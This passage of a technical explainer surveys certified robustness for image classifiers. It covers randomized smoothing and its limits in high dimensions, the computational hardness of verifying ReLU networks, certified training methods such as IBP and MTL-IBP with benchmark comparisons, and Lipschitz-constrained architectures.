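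Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* that Gaussian noise is a poor choice even for l2. In d dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise has a length close to σ√d, so the noisy copies lie in a thin shell far from the original image. With σ = 0.25 and the 150,528 input values of an ImageNet photograph, that length is about 97, while the certified radii in the table of ImageNet results are at most 3. Zhang and colleagues want noise that is often short, so that the base classifier recognises the image, but sometimes very long, so that a shifted cloud of noisy copies still overlaps the original cloud. They multiply the Gaussian density by the noise's length raised to a negative power −k, which moves the shell inwards.

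They report better certified results than earlier methods for the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is consistent with Cohen and colleagues' proof that their bound is tight. The proof shows that no method can certify a larger radius from the same probabilities under Gaussian noise, but other noise can produce different probabilities and has its own formula for the radius.

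### Why σ cannot simply vary with the input

A single σ rarely suits every input. For the example network, with 100,000 samples and σ = 1, the certified radius is typically 1.10 at the origin and 0.14 at (1, 0), which is much closer to the decision boundary. With σ = 0.25, the radius falls to 0.95 at the origin but rises to 0.25 at (1, 0). Using the larger σ for the origin and the smaller one for (1, 0) would seem to give the better radius at both points.

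Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) automate this in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* by using gradient ascent to adjust σ for each input, making the certified radius as large as possible. This raised the best certified accuracy at l2 radius 0.5 by 5.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 points on ImageNet, without retraining the base classifiers.

But the theorem no longer applies, as Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge. Its proof assumes that the noise has the same σ around the original input and the changed input. If the classifier chooses a new σ for the changed input, it takes the vote there over different noise, and the original certificate does not cover the result.

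Alfarra and colleagues give the classifier a memory of every earlier input, its label and its certified region. A new input that falls inside a stored region receives the stored label, and the classifier trims new regions so that regions with different labels never overlap. The certificates are then sound, but the answer to a query can depend on earlier queries. If an attacker submits a changed image before anyone submits the original, the classifier may store the wrong label and then apply it to the original. Alfarra and colleagues found no overlapping regions with different labels in their experiments, but this is weak evidence about attacks, because test images are usually far apart and an attacker would deliberately choose an input close to another.

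In *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) work out what a valid certificate requires when σ varies and no memory is available. They repeat the Neyman–Pearson argument for an original input with noise level σ0 and a changed input with noise level σ1. If σ1 is smaller than σ0, the worst base classifier returns label B inside a ball instead of beyond a flat boundary. If σ1 is larger, it returns B outside a ball.

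These balls are a serious problem in high dimensions because of the thin shells that Zhang and colleagues describe. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so noise with standard deviation σ has a length of about 28σ, give or take 0.7σ. Reducing σ by 5% shortens the typical length by 1.4σ, which moves most of the noise into a region that the original noise seldom reaches. A base classifier could label the old shell A and the new one B, even when both have the same centre, and the B labels would have almost no effect on the original vote.

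Súkeník and colleagues calculated how small the ratio σ1/σ0 can be before certification becomes impossible at any distance.

| Dataset | pA = 0.9 | pA = 0.99 | pA = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

For a CIFAR-10 image with pA = 0.999, a constant σ of 0.5 certifies a radius of about 1.5. If σ varies between inputs, certifying even a radius of 1 requires every point within that distance to have a σ no more than 4.7% below the image's own. The real limit is tighter, because the table covers only the most favourable case, in which the two inputs are almost identical. On ImageNet, σ could fall by no more than 0.3% to 0.6%, which leaves almost no room to adapt it.

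A valid scheme therefore needs a σ that changes very slowly across the input space and a proven limit on how fast it changes. Súkeník and colleagues built such a scheme and tested it on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. It eased some of the problems of a constant σ, but they concluded that the design still needed improvement.

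## Why do the guarantees shrink as inputs grow?

Exact verifiers can take exponentially long to find a proof for a large image, though the proof means as much as it would for a small one. Randomized smoothing always finishes, but the l2 radius it certifies allows a smaller change per pixel as the number of pixels grows.

### Why exact verification is hard

Katz and colleagues argued in the Reluplex paper that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". Here the question is whether an adversarial example exists, and the evidence is the example itself. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves any of them in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size). Most computer scientists believe none exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

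The proof turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three conditions such as "X1 is true, or X2 is true, or X3 is false". The question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that 1 − x reverses a variable, and let q1, q2 and q3 be the values of a clause's three conditions. Then

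1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

is 1 if at least one condition holds and 0 if none does. The network adds up these values to count the satisfied clauses. A fast verifier could check whether the count can reach the total number of clauses, and would therefore solve 3-SAT.

A network's inputs are real numbers, so the construction also has to force each one to be 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found that the original test for whether an input is near 0 or 1 wrongly accepts 1/2. If every input is 1/2, the three conditions of each clause add up to 1.5, so the network treats every clause as satisfied, even in a formula with no solution. They fixed the test with |x − 1/2|, which two ReLUs can compute. For x between 0 and 1, it reaches its maximum of 1/2 only at 0 and 1.

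They also showed that one hidden layer and one output are enough to make the problem hard. Their network can be written as a robustness query. For a formula with n variables, let the margin be

m(x) = n/2 − (sum of |xi − 1/2| over the variables) + (sum of ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) over the clauses).

Every coordinate of the original input is 1/2, and ε is 1/2, so the attacker can set each coordinate to any value from 0 to 1. The table shows four points for a formula with the single clause "X1, or X2, or not X3".

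| Input | n/2 minus the first sum | Clause term | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (0, 0, 1), which fails the clause | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| (1, 0, 1), which satisfies the clause | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The margin is never negative, and it is zero only at a true/false assignment that satisfies every clause. So the input is robust exactly when the formula has no solution.

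An adversarial example is short and easy to check, but a proof of robustness may not be. Proving robustness is coNP-complete, so if every robust network had a short, easily checked proof, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most computer scientists doubt. A better proof format can therefore shorten many of Marabou's proofs, but probably not all. An attack that always finds the worst perturbation is no easier to build than a complete verifier. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) uses the result of Katz and colleagues to show that finding the worst perturbation in a box is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

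### Unstable ReLUs and the number of cases

Sälzer and Lange also filled a gap in the argument that verification is in NP. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing an adversarial input and running the network on it, but did not show that a suitable input can always be written with few enough digits to check in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is active or inactive, then use linear programming to find a suitable input in polynomial time, if one exists.

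In their argument, the difficulty comes from the unstable ReLUs, whose states a verifier has to guess. With k unstable ReLUs there are at most 2^k cases, each a linear program. If k has a fixed limit, verification takes polynomial time, however many stable ReLUs the network contains. Tjeng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 1,906 unstable ReLUs, which would allow up to 2^1906 cases, but their verifier succeeded because its bounds ruled out nearly all of them at once.

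### Do smaller or simpler problems escape?

Verification remains hard in the worst case even when ε is small. According to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), it is coNP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output on any set of inputs that contains an open region, however tiny. Sälzer and Lange proved that verification also remains hard when a network's weights and constants are limited to zero, one positive number and one negative number.

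Having few inputs helps more, because it limits the number of linear regions that a verifier would have to check. The example network has four regions. A single layer of 100 ReLUs has at most 5,051 with two inputs and about 79 million with five. With 100 or more inputs, it can have 2^100, or about 10^30. Checking every region of a network with ℓ layers (counting the output layer), n neurons per hidden layer and d inputs takes time proportional to n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in the network's size.

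Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that, under standard assumptions, no verification algorithm can have a running time that is exponential in d alone, such as 2^d times a polynomial in the network's size. If 3-SAT requires exponential time (the exponential time hypothesis), the exponent of n in the running time must grow in proportion to d when the number of layers is fixed. Checking the regions one by one is then essentially the best possible approach in the worst case.

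Their proof uses the problem of finding k mutually connected nodes in a graph, one of each of k colours. They build a network with one input per colour, whose maximum output is k + k(k−1)/2 if such a group exists and at least 1 lower if it does not. In earlier reductions, the number of inputs grew with the size of the whole problem. Because this one needs only k inputs, the known difficulty of finding groups as k grows carries over to finding the network's maximum output as the number of inputs, d, grows.

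Depth causes a similar problem. Froese and colleagues show that deciding whether a network can produce a positive output is NP-hard even with a single input, if the number of layers is unlimited. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that verification is still coNP-complete for networks only four neurons wide that are applied repeatedly to their own output. Without a limit on the number of repetitions, no algorithm can solve the problem in every case.

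An approximate answer can be just as hard to find. An incomplete verifier would be very useful if it always certified at least half of the exact radius. But *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of about ln n of the true l1 radius for networks with n neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is 9.2, so a fast verifier could certify as little as a ninth of the radius for some networks. That figure is a rough guide because the theorem describes what happens as n becomes large, and it covers only the l1 norm. Froese and colleagues prove a related result, that approximating a network's maximum output within any constant factor is NP-hard.

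All these proofs use networks built to be hard, and training may never produce anything like them. Perhaps the hard cases depend on exactly matched weights, and adding a little random noise would make them easy. Smoothed analysis studies this possibility by letting an adversary choose a problem and then adding random noise to every number in it. It explains why the simplex method is fast in practice although some linear programs make it exponentially slow.

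*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that adding small random noise to a network's weights does not make exact verification easy in general. The proof starts from formulas that either have a solution or leave at least a tenth of their clauses unsatisfied under every assignment. Telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard. The proof turns a formula with m clauses into a network whose maximum output is m/3 if the formula has a solution and at most 0.3m if it does not. It then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to weights between −1 and 1. The combined effect of the noise grows with m, but the gap between the two outputs also grows, and it is large enough that the noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). A verifier that was fast on average over the noise, for every starting network, would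 therefore give a fast randomized algorithm for every problem in NP.

Soltanalian states explicitly that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard. Measured running time is still the best evidence about those networks, and it varies enormously between networks of the same size.

### How extra pixels make ReLUs unstable

Verifiers struggle with ordinary networks on large images partly because l-infinity changes add up across inputs. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear example, changing every network input by ε can move a first-layer neuron's input by up to ε times the sum of the neuron's absolute weights. The hardness results do not explain why verifiers struggle with these networks.

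In a dense first layer, each neuron takes a weighted sum of all d inputs. A common initialisation draws each weight at random with mean zero and variance 1/d, which keeps this sum at roughly the same size whatever d is. For Gaussian weights, the average absolute weight is then about 0.8/√d, so the absolute values of the d weights add up to about 0.8·√d. Changing each input by up to ε can therefore move the sum by about 0.8·ε·√d.

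With pixel values between 0 and 1 and no added constants, the neuron's input has a standard deviation of at most 1. Its ReLU is unstable when this input is closer to zero than the largest possible shift. The last column of the table gives the resulting minimum share of unstable ReLUs.

| Images | Inputs | Largest shift at ε = 8/255 | Unstable first-layer ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1.4 | At least 83% |
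| TinyImageNet, as cropped for the competition | 9,408 | 2.4 | At least 98% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 9.7 | Practically all |

An l2 perturbation of size ε can move a neuron's input by at most ε times the Euclidean length of its weight vector, and that length is about 1 here for any d. The growth comes from the l-infinity set, whose corners lie at a Euclidean distance of ε√d from the centre.

Trained networks don't have random weights, and most image classifiers begin with convolutional layers, in which each neuron reads only a small patch. A 3-by-3 patch of a colour image has 27 values, so with weight variance 1/27 the largest shift is 0.13 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But the number of neurons still grows with the image. The first layer of a ResNet-50 applies 64 filters to 7-by-7 patches. Its largest shift is about 0.3 for any image size, but it has 802,816 outputs for an ImageNet photograph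 and would have 16,384 for a CIFAR-10 image. If the same share of ReLUs is unstable in both cases, the larger image has 49 times as many unstable ones.

Convolution also limits the shift only in the first layer. Suppose each neuron in a second 3-by-3 layer receives 576 values from the first layer's 64 channels. Interval arithmetic treats all 576 values as if they could take their worst settings at once, which can multiply the shift by 19, from 0.13 to about 2.5. Without the ReLUs between them, the two layers could shift the neuron's input by only about 0.2. Most of the 2.5 comes from combinations of values that no single image can produce. Bound propagation removes some of this excess, but each unstable ReLU adds some back.

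### What an l2 radius means per pixel

Randomized smoothing avoids both the hardness results and the unstable ReLUs. However, it certifies an l2 radius, while many attacks change every pixel slightly.

Changing each of the d inputs by ε produces a change with an l2 length of ε√d. An l2 radius of r therefore guarantees an l-infinity radius of only r/√d.

| Images | l-infinity radius guaranteed by an l2 radius of 0.5 | l2 radius needed to cover 8/255 |
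|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.6/255 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 0.33/255 | 12.2 |

On ImageNet, a certified radius of 0.5 does not cover a change of one brightness level in every pixel. Even a radius of 3, at which Cohen and colleagues certified only 12% of their test images, corresponds to an l-infinity radius of about 2/255. Certifying a radius of 12.2 with 100,000 samples per image would require noise with a standard deviation σ of at least 3.2 in each pixel, more than three times the range from black to white.

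For some base classifiers, the conversion by √d cannot be improved. If the base classifier is linear and gives every pixel the same weight, smoothing certifies the input's exact l2 distance r to the decision boundary. Moving every pixel by r/√d in the right direction reaches that boundary.

### Could other noise do better?

Gaussian noise may be the wrong choice for l-infinity. Several groups studied this possibility in 2020, also for the lp norms between l2 and l-infinity.

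Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) showed in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that the largest lp radius smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), where d is the number of inputs. This holds for a broad class of distributions when the noise is drawn independently from the same distribution for every coordinate. For l-infinity, the rate is 1/√d, the same as for Gaussian noise. Uniform noise inside an l1 ball or a cube has a lower limit, proportional to 1/d. ImageNet photographs have 49 times as many inputs as CIFAR-10 images, so the 1/√d limit is 7 times smaller for ImageNet and the 1/d limit is 49 times smaller.

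Yang and colleagues proved a more general theorem, which allows any noise distribution and even lets the distribution change from one input to the next. It makes three assumptions:

- The certificate uses only the probability of the winning label, so it has to be valid for every base classifier with that probability.
- There are two labels. Current certificates for more labels compare only the top two, so the limit applies to them as well.
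- For any two inputs at distance 1 or more, some base classifier must give noticeably different votes. Without this condition, noise strong enough to hide every image would count as perfectly robust.

Under these assumptions, the certified l-infinity radius is at most a constant times 1/√d. For l1 and l2, the limit is a constant that does not depend on d. The theorem does not give useful values for the constants, so it shows how the radius scales but not how large it is for a particular dataset.

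The proof measures how far apart the noise distributions around different inputs are. Robustness requires the distributions around nearby inputs to overlap heavily, while the third assumption requires those around distant inputs to be different enough for a classifier to tell apart. These requirements conflict under the l-infinity norm, where changing all d coordinates by 1 is no larger a change than changing one of them by 1. Each of the d single-coordinate changes must noticeably shift the noise distribution, and a standard result in geometry implies that d such shifts together amount to roughly √d times one of them. To keep this combined effect small, the certified radius has to shrink by a factor of √d.

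Yang and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Blum and colleagues, who showed that any noise suitable for p above 2 must be large in each coordinate. Yang and colleagues regard this as indirect evidence, since large noise does not by itself prove that a classifier fails. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) cites six papers to support the view that certified radii vanish as the dimension grows.

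The certified l2 radius shrinks only if the total length of the noise stays fixed while the number of pixels grows. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a 2021 theorem by Wu and colleagues for continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin. Let L be the radius of a ball that contains slightly more of the noise than the winning label's share of the vote. The certified l2 radius is then below 5L/√d. The length of Gaussian noise is close to σ√d, so √d cancels and the limit is about 5σ for any dimension.

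### Higher resolution

Cohen and colleagues argued that large images do not put smoothing at a disadvantage, because a classifier can tolerate more noise at higher resolution. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) lists this argument alongside the later impossibility results.

Enlarging an image does not by itself change the l-infinity guarantee. If a CIFAR-10 image is enlarged sevenfold in each direction, to the size of an ImageNet photograph, every pixel becomes a block of 49 copies. A classifier can average each block, which reduces independent noise by a factor of 7. It therefore tolerates a σ seven times as large, and its certified l2 radius also grows sevenfold. But the l2 radius needed to cover an l-infinity perturbation of 8/255 grows by the same factor, from 1.74 to 12.2.

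This does not contradict the theorem of Yang and colleagues, which predicts a sevenfold loss, because the theorem's third assumption does not hold here. They call the assumption very mild, but for l-infinity it requires the smoothed classifier to distinguish two images that differ in a single pixel. The classifier that averages blocks cannot do this under the stronger noise, and it does not need to. The theorem is correct, but it applies to image classification only to the extent that single pixels matter.

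Real photographs lie somewhere between the two cases. Averaging helps because neighbouring pixels are similar, but they are not identical, and strong noise hides fine detail. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, this loss of detail sharply reduces clean accuracy at larger σ.

### Projecting onto fewer dimensions

A classifier can also discard the extra dimensions before adding noise. The 2023 survey describes work showing that dimensionality reduction improves the guarantees in theory, assuming realistic images occupy only a small part of the input space.

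Averaging blocks of pixels before smoothing reduces the radius required. For example, averaging each 7-by-7 block shrinks an ImageNet photograph from 224 by 224 pixels to 32 by 32, and smoothing can then be applied to the small image. If no original pixel changes by more than 8/255, no average does either, so the change to the small image has an l2 length of at most 1.74. A certified radius of 1.74 for the small image therefore covers changes of up to 8/255 per pixel in the full photograph, which would require a radius of 12.2 if smoothed directly. However, the classifier has to recognise 1,000 classes from 32-by-32 images.

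A learned projection might keep more useful information than simple averaging, but an attacker can exploit the projection too. A certificate for the compressed image applies to the original only if there is a proven limit on how much the projection can amplify a change. This limit is easy to calculate for a linear projection, but finding it for a neural network is another verification problem.

### Learning more about the base classifier

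The theorem of Yang and colleagues also assumes that the certificate uses only one probability. Measuring more about the base classifier can rule out some of the worst cases. Double sampling, for example, also takes a vote under a second noise distribution.

The one-dimensional classifier from the previous section, which returns B only between −0.61 and 0.61, shows how much a second vote at a different noise level can help. At zero, B gets 46% of the vote with σ = 1 and 78% with σ = 0.5. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other region with 46% of the wider noise contains as much as 78% of the narrower noise, so the two percentages determine B's region exactly. A therefore wins the σ = 1 vote at every point, and the certified radius rises from 0.1 to infinity.

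This example is unusually favourable because it uses exact probabilities and B's region is the most concentrated one possible. With sampled votes or a less extreme region, many base classifiers would fit both results, and the gain would be smaller.

Other methods use how quickly the vote changes as the input moves. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* cites earlier work that obtained larger radii from such first-order or second-order information. Yang and colleagues mention an algorithm by Dvijotham and colleagues that calculates many statistics of the base classifier. It also increases the certified radius, but takes about 100 times as long as methods that use only the winning label's probability.

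## Can a network be trained to be easier to certify?

Tjeng and colleagues found that an MNIST network trained on PGD examples took 39 times as long to verify as a network of the same design given certified training. Researchers therefore try to train networks that are easier to verify, or choose an architecture that comes with a certificate. Both approaches usually reduce clean accuracy.

### Two bounds on the worst-case loss

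Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the network does on the training examples. With two labels and margin m, the usual cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). It is close to zero when the margin is large and exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, when the network predicts the wrong label.

The goal of robust training is to reduce the largest loss in the perturbation set. Computing this loss exactly would require solving a verification problem for every training image at every step, so training methods approximate it. Adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues formulated in 2018, runs a PGD attack and minimises the loss at the point it finds. The loss at that point is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training minimises an upper bound, calculated from a proven lower bound on the margin. The losses for the example network at the origin with ε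 = 1 are as follows.

| How the margin is found | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| Weak attack that moves only x2 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Exact worst case | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Triangle relaxation | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| Interval arithmetic | −1.5 | 1.70 |

If an upper bound is below 0.69, the input is certified.

### Training with a dual bound

The triangle relaxation turns verification into a linear program, but solving one for every training image and wrong label is too slow. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) avoids this by using the program's dual, a maximisation problem paired with the original minimisation. Any solution that satisfies the dual's constraints, even if it isn't the best one, gives a lower bound on the original minimum.

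They showed that one backward pass through a slightly modified network produces such a solution. In the example, each ReLU output starts with a weight of 1. The pass multiplies it by u/(u − l), which is 1/2 here, and carries it back to the inputs. The weights for x1 add up to 1 and those for x2 cancel. The attacker can therefore lower the margin by ε through x1, and the relaxation subtracts another ε for each ReLU, giving the bound 2.5 − 3ε. CROWN finds the same bound. Gradient descent can then raise the bound by changing the network's weights.

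On MNIST at an l-infinity radius of 0.1, Wong and Kolter trained a convolutional network with a proven error below 5.8% under any attack. A concurrent method by Raghunathan and colleagues, limited to two-layer networks, guaranteed an error of at most 35%. Wong and Kolter's bound can also flag suspicious inputs after training. An adversarial example lies within the radius of an input with a different label, so it can never be certified. Refusing every uncertified input therefore stops all such attacks, but it also rejects some harmless inputs.

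### Interval bounds and the warm-up schedule

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues got better results with interval arithmetic, the loosest bound in the table, in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. It gives the correct label its lowest possible score and every other label its highest possible score, then calculates the usual loss from these scores.

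IBP works because training changes the network until the loose bound becomes tight. To see how, replace the weight of x2 in the example with an adjustable number w between 0 and 1:

m(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + w·x2) − ReLU(x1 − w·x2).

| w | Exact robust radius | Certified by the dual bound | Certified by interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.833 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.833 |
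| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The exact worst case at the origin does not depend on w, so exact robust training there would not push w in either direction. The interval bound on the margin is 2.5 − 2(1 + w)ε, so IBP training pushes w towards zero, where the bound is exact. But at w = 0 the network's output no longer depends on x2. The network gives the point (0, 3) label A, whereas the original network gives it label B. If x2 helps to distinguish the labels, clean accuracy falls.

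Applying this loss at full strength from the start makes training unstable, so Gowal and colleagues introduce it gradually. They minimise

κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (worst-case loss from IBP),

and lower κ from 1 to 1/2 during training. Meanwhile, they raise ε from zero to its target value, or slightly beyond it. At ε = 0 both losses are the same, and each small increase gives the network time to adapt before the next. Later methods often begin with a few warm-up epochs (passes through the training data) on the ordinary loss alone. They also start with smaller random weights, which keep the intervals from growing too quickly through the layers.

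Gowal and colleagues compared their proven error rates with the best earlier results for single models.

| Task | Earlier proven error | With IBP training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.23% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 19.32% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% |

They obtained these errors by running a MIP verifier after training. They also trained a network on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Its proven error at ε = 1/255 was 93.87%, so about 6% of the images were certified. Random guessing would classify about 0.1% of them correctly.

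### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Training with a tighter relaxation often produces a worse network, even though a tighter relaxation gives a better estimate of the worst-case loss. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) attributes this to how the bounds respond when the weights change.

CROWN's bound can jump when the weights change slightly. For a ReLU whose input ranges from l to u, its usual rule gives the lower line a slope of 1 if u is larger than −l and 0 otherwise. If the range is −1 to 1.01, the lower line's value at an input of −1 is −1. If a tiny weight change shifts the range to −1.01 to 1, that value becomes 0. Gradient descent relies on local slopes, which don't reflect such a jump. Zonotope bounds can be continuous, but the paper found them highly sensitive to weight changes from early in training, which also makes them hard to optimise. Interval bounds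 change more smoothly.

Tighter bounds lag behind IBP because they are harder to optimise, so they could still overtake it if someone found a better way to train with them. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) cites evidence that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions, as well as recent attempts to overcome the training difficulties. So far IBP has kept its lead. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), IBP is at the core of all the recent leading methods for certified training.

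### Combining attacks and bounds

Pure IBP restricts the weights more than robustness requires, as the example with w shows. Newer methods restrict them less by combining IBP with an adversarial attack. Their training loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the certificate is still valid because a separate verifier checks the network after training.

SABR first runs PGD to find a damaging input, then applies IBP to a small box around it. In the example at ε = 1, suppose PGD finds (1, 0) and the box has radius 0.2. SABR centres the box at (0.8, 0) to keep it within the perturbation set. IBP on this box gives a lower bound of 0.1 on the margin, much closer to the true minimum of 0.5 than the −1.5 for the whole set. But if PGD stops at (0, 1), the small box gives 1.3, which is above the true minimum.

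MTL-IBP runs the attack and IBP separately and takes a weighted average of their losses. Weighting the IBP loss of 1.70 by 0.2 and the weak attack's loss of 0.20 by 0.8 gives 0.50, close to the true value of 0.47. A third method, TAPS, uses IBP for the first layers and PGD for the rest, so IBP's overestimate and PGD's underestimate partly cancel.

### What equal tuning changes

Papers on certified training often copy their competitors' published scores, even when those scores came from shorter training or weaker verifiers. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained the main methods in one codebase, corrected errors in how earlier code normalised the data between layers, and tuned every method systematically. All the networks below have the same seven-layer convolutional design.

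| Task | Standard training: clean | PGD training: clean | PGD training: under attack | IBP: clean | IBP: certified | MTL-IBP: clean | MTL-IBP: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 99.43% | 93.83% | 98.54% | 93.80% | 98.74% | 93.90% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 88.67% | 72.41% | 67.49% | 55.99% | 78.82% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 78.71% | 35.93% | 48.51% | 35.28% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
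| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.78% | 33.16% | 26.77% | 19.82% | 35.97% | 27.73% |

The certified networks lose little clean accuracy on MNIST but a lot on the photographs in CIFAR-10, where MTL-IBP lowers it by 12 percentage points at 2/255 and 37 at 8/255. PGD training lowers accuracy much less, but its networks are very hard to certify. The verifier failed to certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each, so Mao and colleagues put certified accuracy at roughly zero. Ten images is a small sample, and failing to certify the networks does not show that they are vulnerable.

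Tuning the methods equally also narrowed the advantage of the newer ones. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was 10.4 points above IBP's in the published results and 8.4 points above it after retraining. At 8/255, the gap fell from 0.5 points to 0.1.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that even a well-tuned comparison is misleading if it reports only one setting per method, because a method can usually gain certified accuracy by giving up clean accuracy. They searched for each method's best combinations of the two and found that several older methods had been badly undertuned. One was CROWN-IBP, which uses interval bounds for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, new settings raised its clean accuracy from 67.60% in CTBench to 76.33%, and its certified accuracy from 57.11%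 to 60.94%. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP improved to 39.75% clean and 30.67% certified accuracy.

No method was best in every setting. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, SABR generally did best when clean accuracy mattered more, and MTL-IBP generally did best when certified accuracy mattered more. At 8/255 the differences were small, and plain IBP was still competitive. Progress at this radius has been slow. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues reported a proven error of 67.96%, equivalent to a certified accuracy of 32.04%, and the best figures in the 2026 comparison are only about three percentage points higher, at about 35%.

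These scores are also somewhat inflated because Kaulen and colleagues, like much of the field, chose settings by looking at test-set results. When they chose settings using separate validation images, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse.

### Penalising unstable ReLUs

A more direct way to speed up an exact verifier is to reduce the number of ReLUs it may have to split. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) adds a training penalty that encourages the lower and upper bounds on each ReLU's input to have the same sign. It also encourages weights of zero, because a neuron with fewer connections usually has a narrower input range.

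Sparser weights alone made some previously intractable verification problems solvable. The stability penalty then made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. It can be added to many training methods and helps many kinds of verifier, because it changes the network without tying it to one particular bound. But as Gowal and colleagues note, it gives no useful measure of certified accuracy during training, so the developer has to run a verifier afterwards to find out how well it worked.

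Certified training also stabilises ReLUs without an explicit penalty. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable ReLUs in MNIST networks by running the networks on randomly perturbed inputs. At ε = 0.1, IBP training left about a third as many unstable ReLUs as EDAC, a strong form of adversarial training, partly because IBP switches many neurons off. An inactive neuron is easy to verify but contributes nothing to the network's output. At the same ε, TAPS and MTL-IBP switched off even more neurons than IBP but were more accurate, which casts doubt on the earlier assumption that inactive neurons explain IBP's poor clean accuracy.

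### Limiting how fast the output can change

Some networks come with a certificate by design. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. If the margin has a Lipschitz constant of at most K in the l2 norm and equals m at some input, no change to that input shorter than m/K can bring the margin to zero. Brau and colleagues explain that computing such a certificate takes only one pass through the network.

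Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound on K. In the example network, the first layer can lengthen a change by at most √2, the ReLUs never lengthen it, and the final sum can lengthen it by at most another factor of √2. So K is at most 2, and the certified l2 radius at the origin is 2.5/2 = 1.25, which is the exact value. At (−1, 0) the margin is also 2.5, so the certified radius is again 1.25, but the nearest point with label B is 2.25 away. The certified radius is too small there because a single constant for the whole network has to allow for its steepest region, even where the function is flat.

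The product of layer constants can also be far too large in a deep network. If one layer doubles changes in one direction and the next doubles them in another, the product is 4, even if no change grows fourfold. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they preserve the length of every change. Similarly, the example's bound is exact because its first-layer matrix is an orthogonal matrix multiplied by √2.

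Ordinary training steps do not keep a matrix orthogonal. Earlier designs rebuilt an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained numbers at every step, which was slow, and most had no more than 32 million parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead takes each training step along the set of orthogonal matrices. Because the steps are small, a few matrix multiplications can approximate the update, and a correction at the end of each epoch removes the accumulated error.

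LipNeXt also replaces convolutions. The paper proves that a filter on a single image channel preserves all distances only if it has one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, assuming that the image wraps around at its edges. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels.

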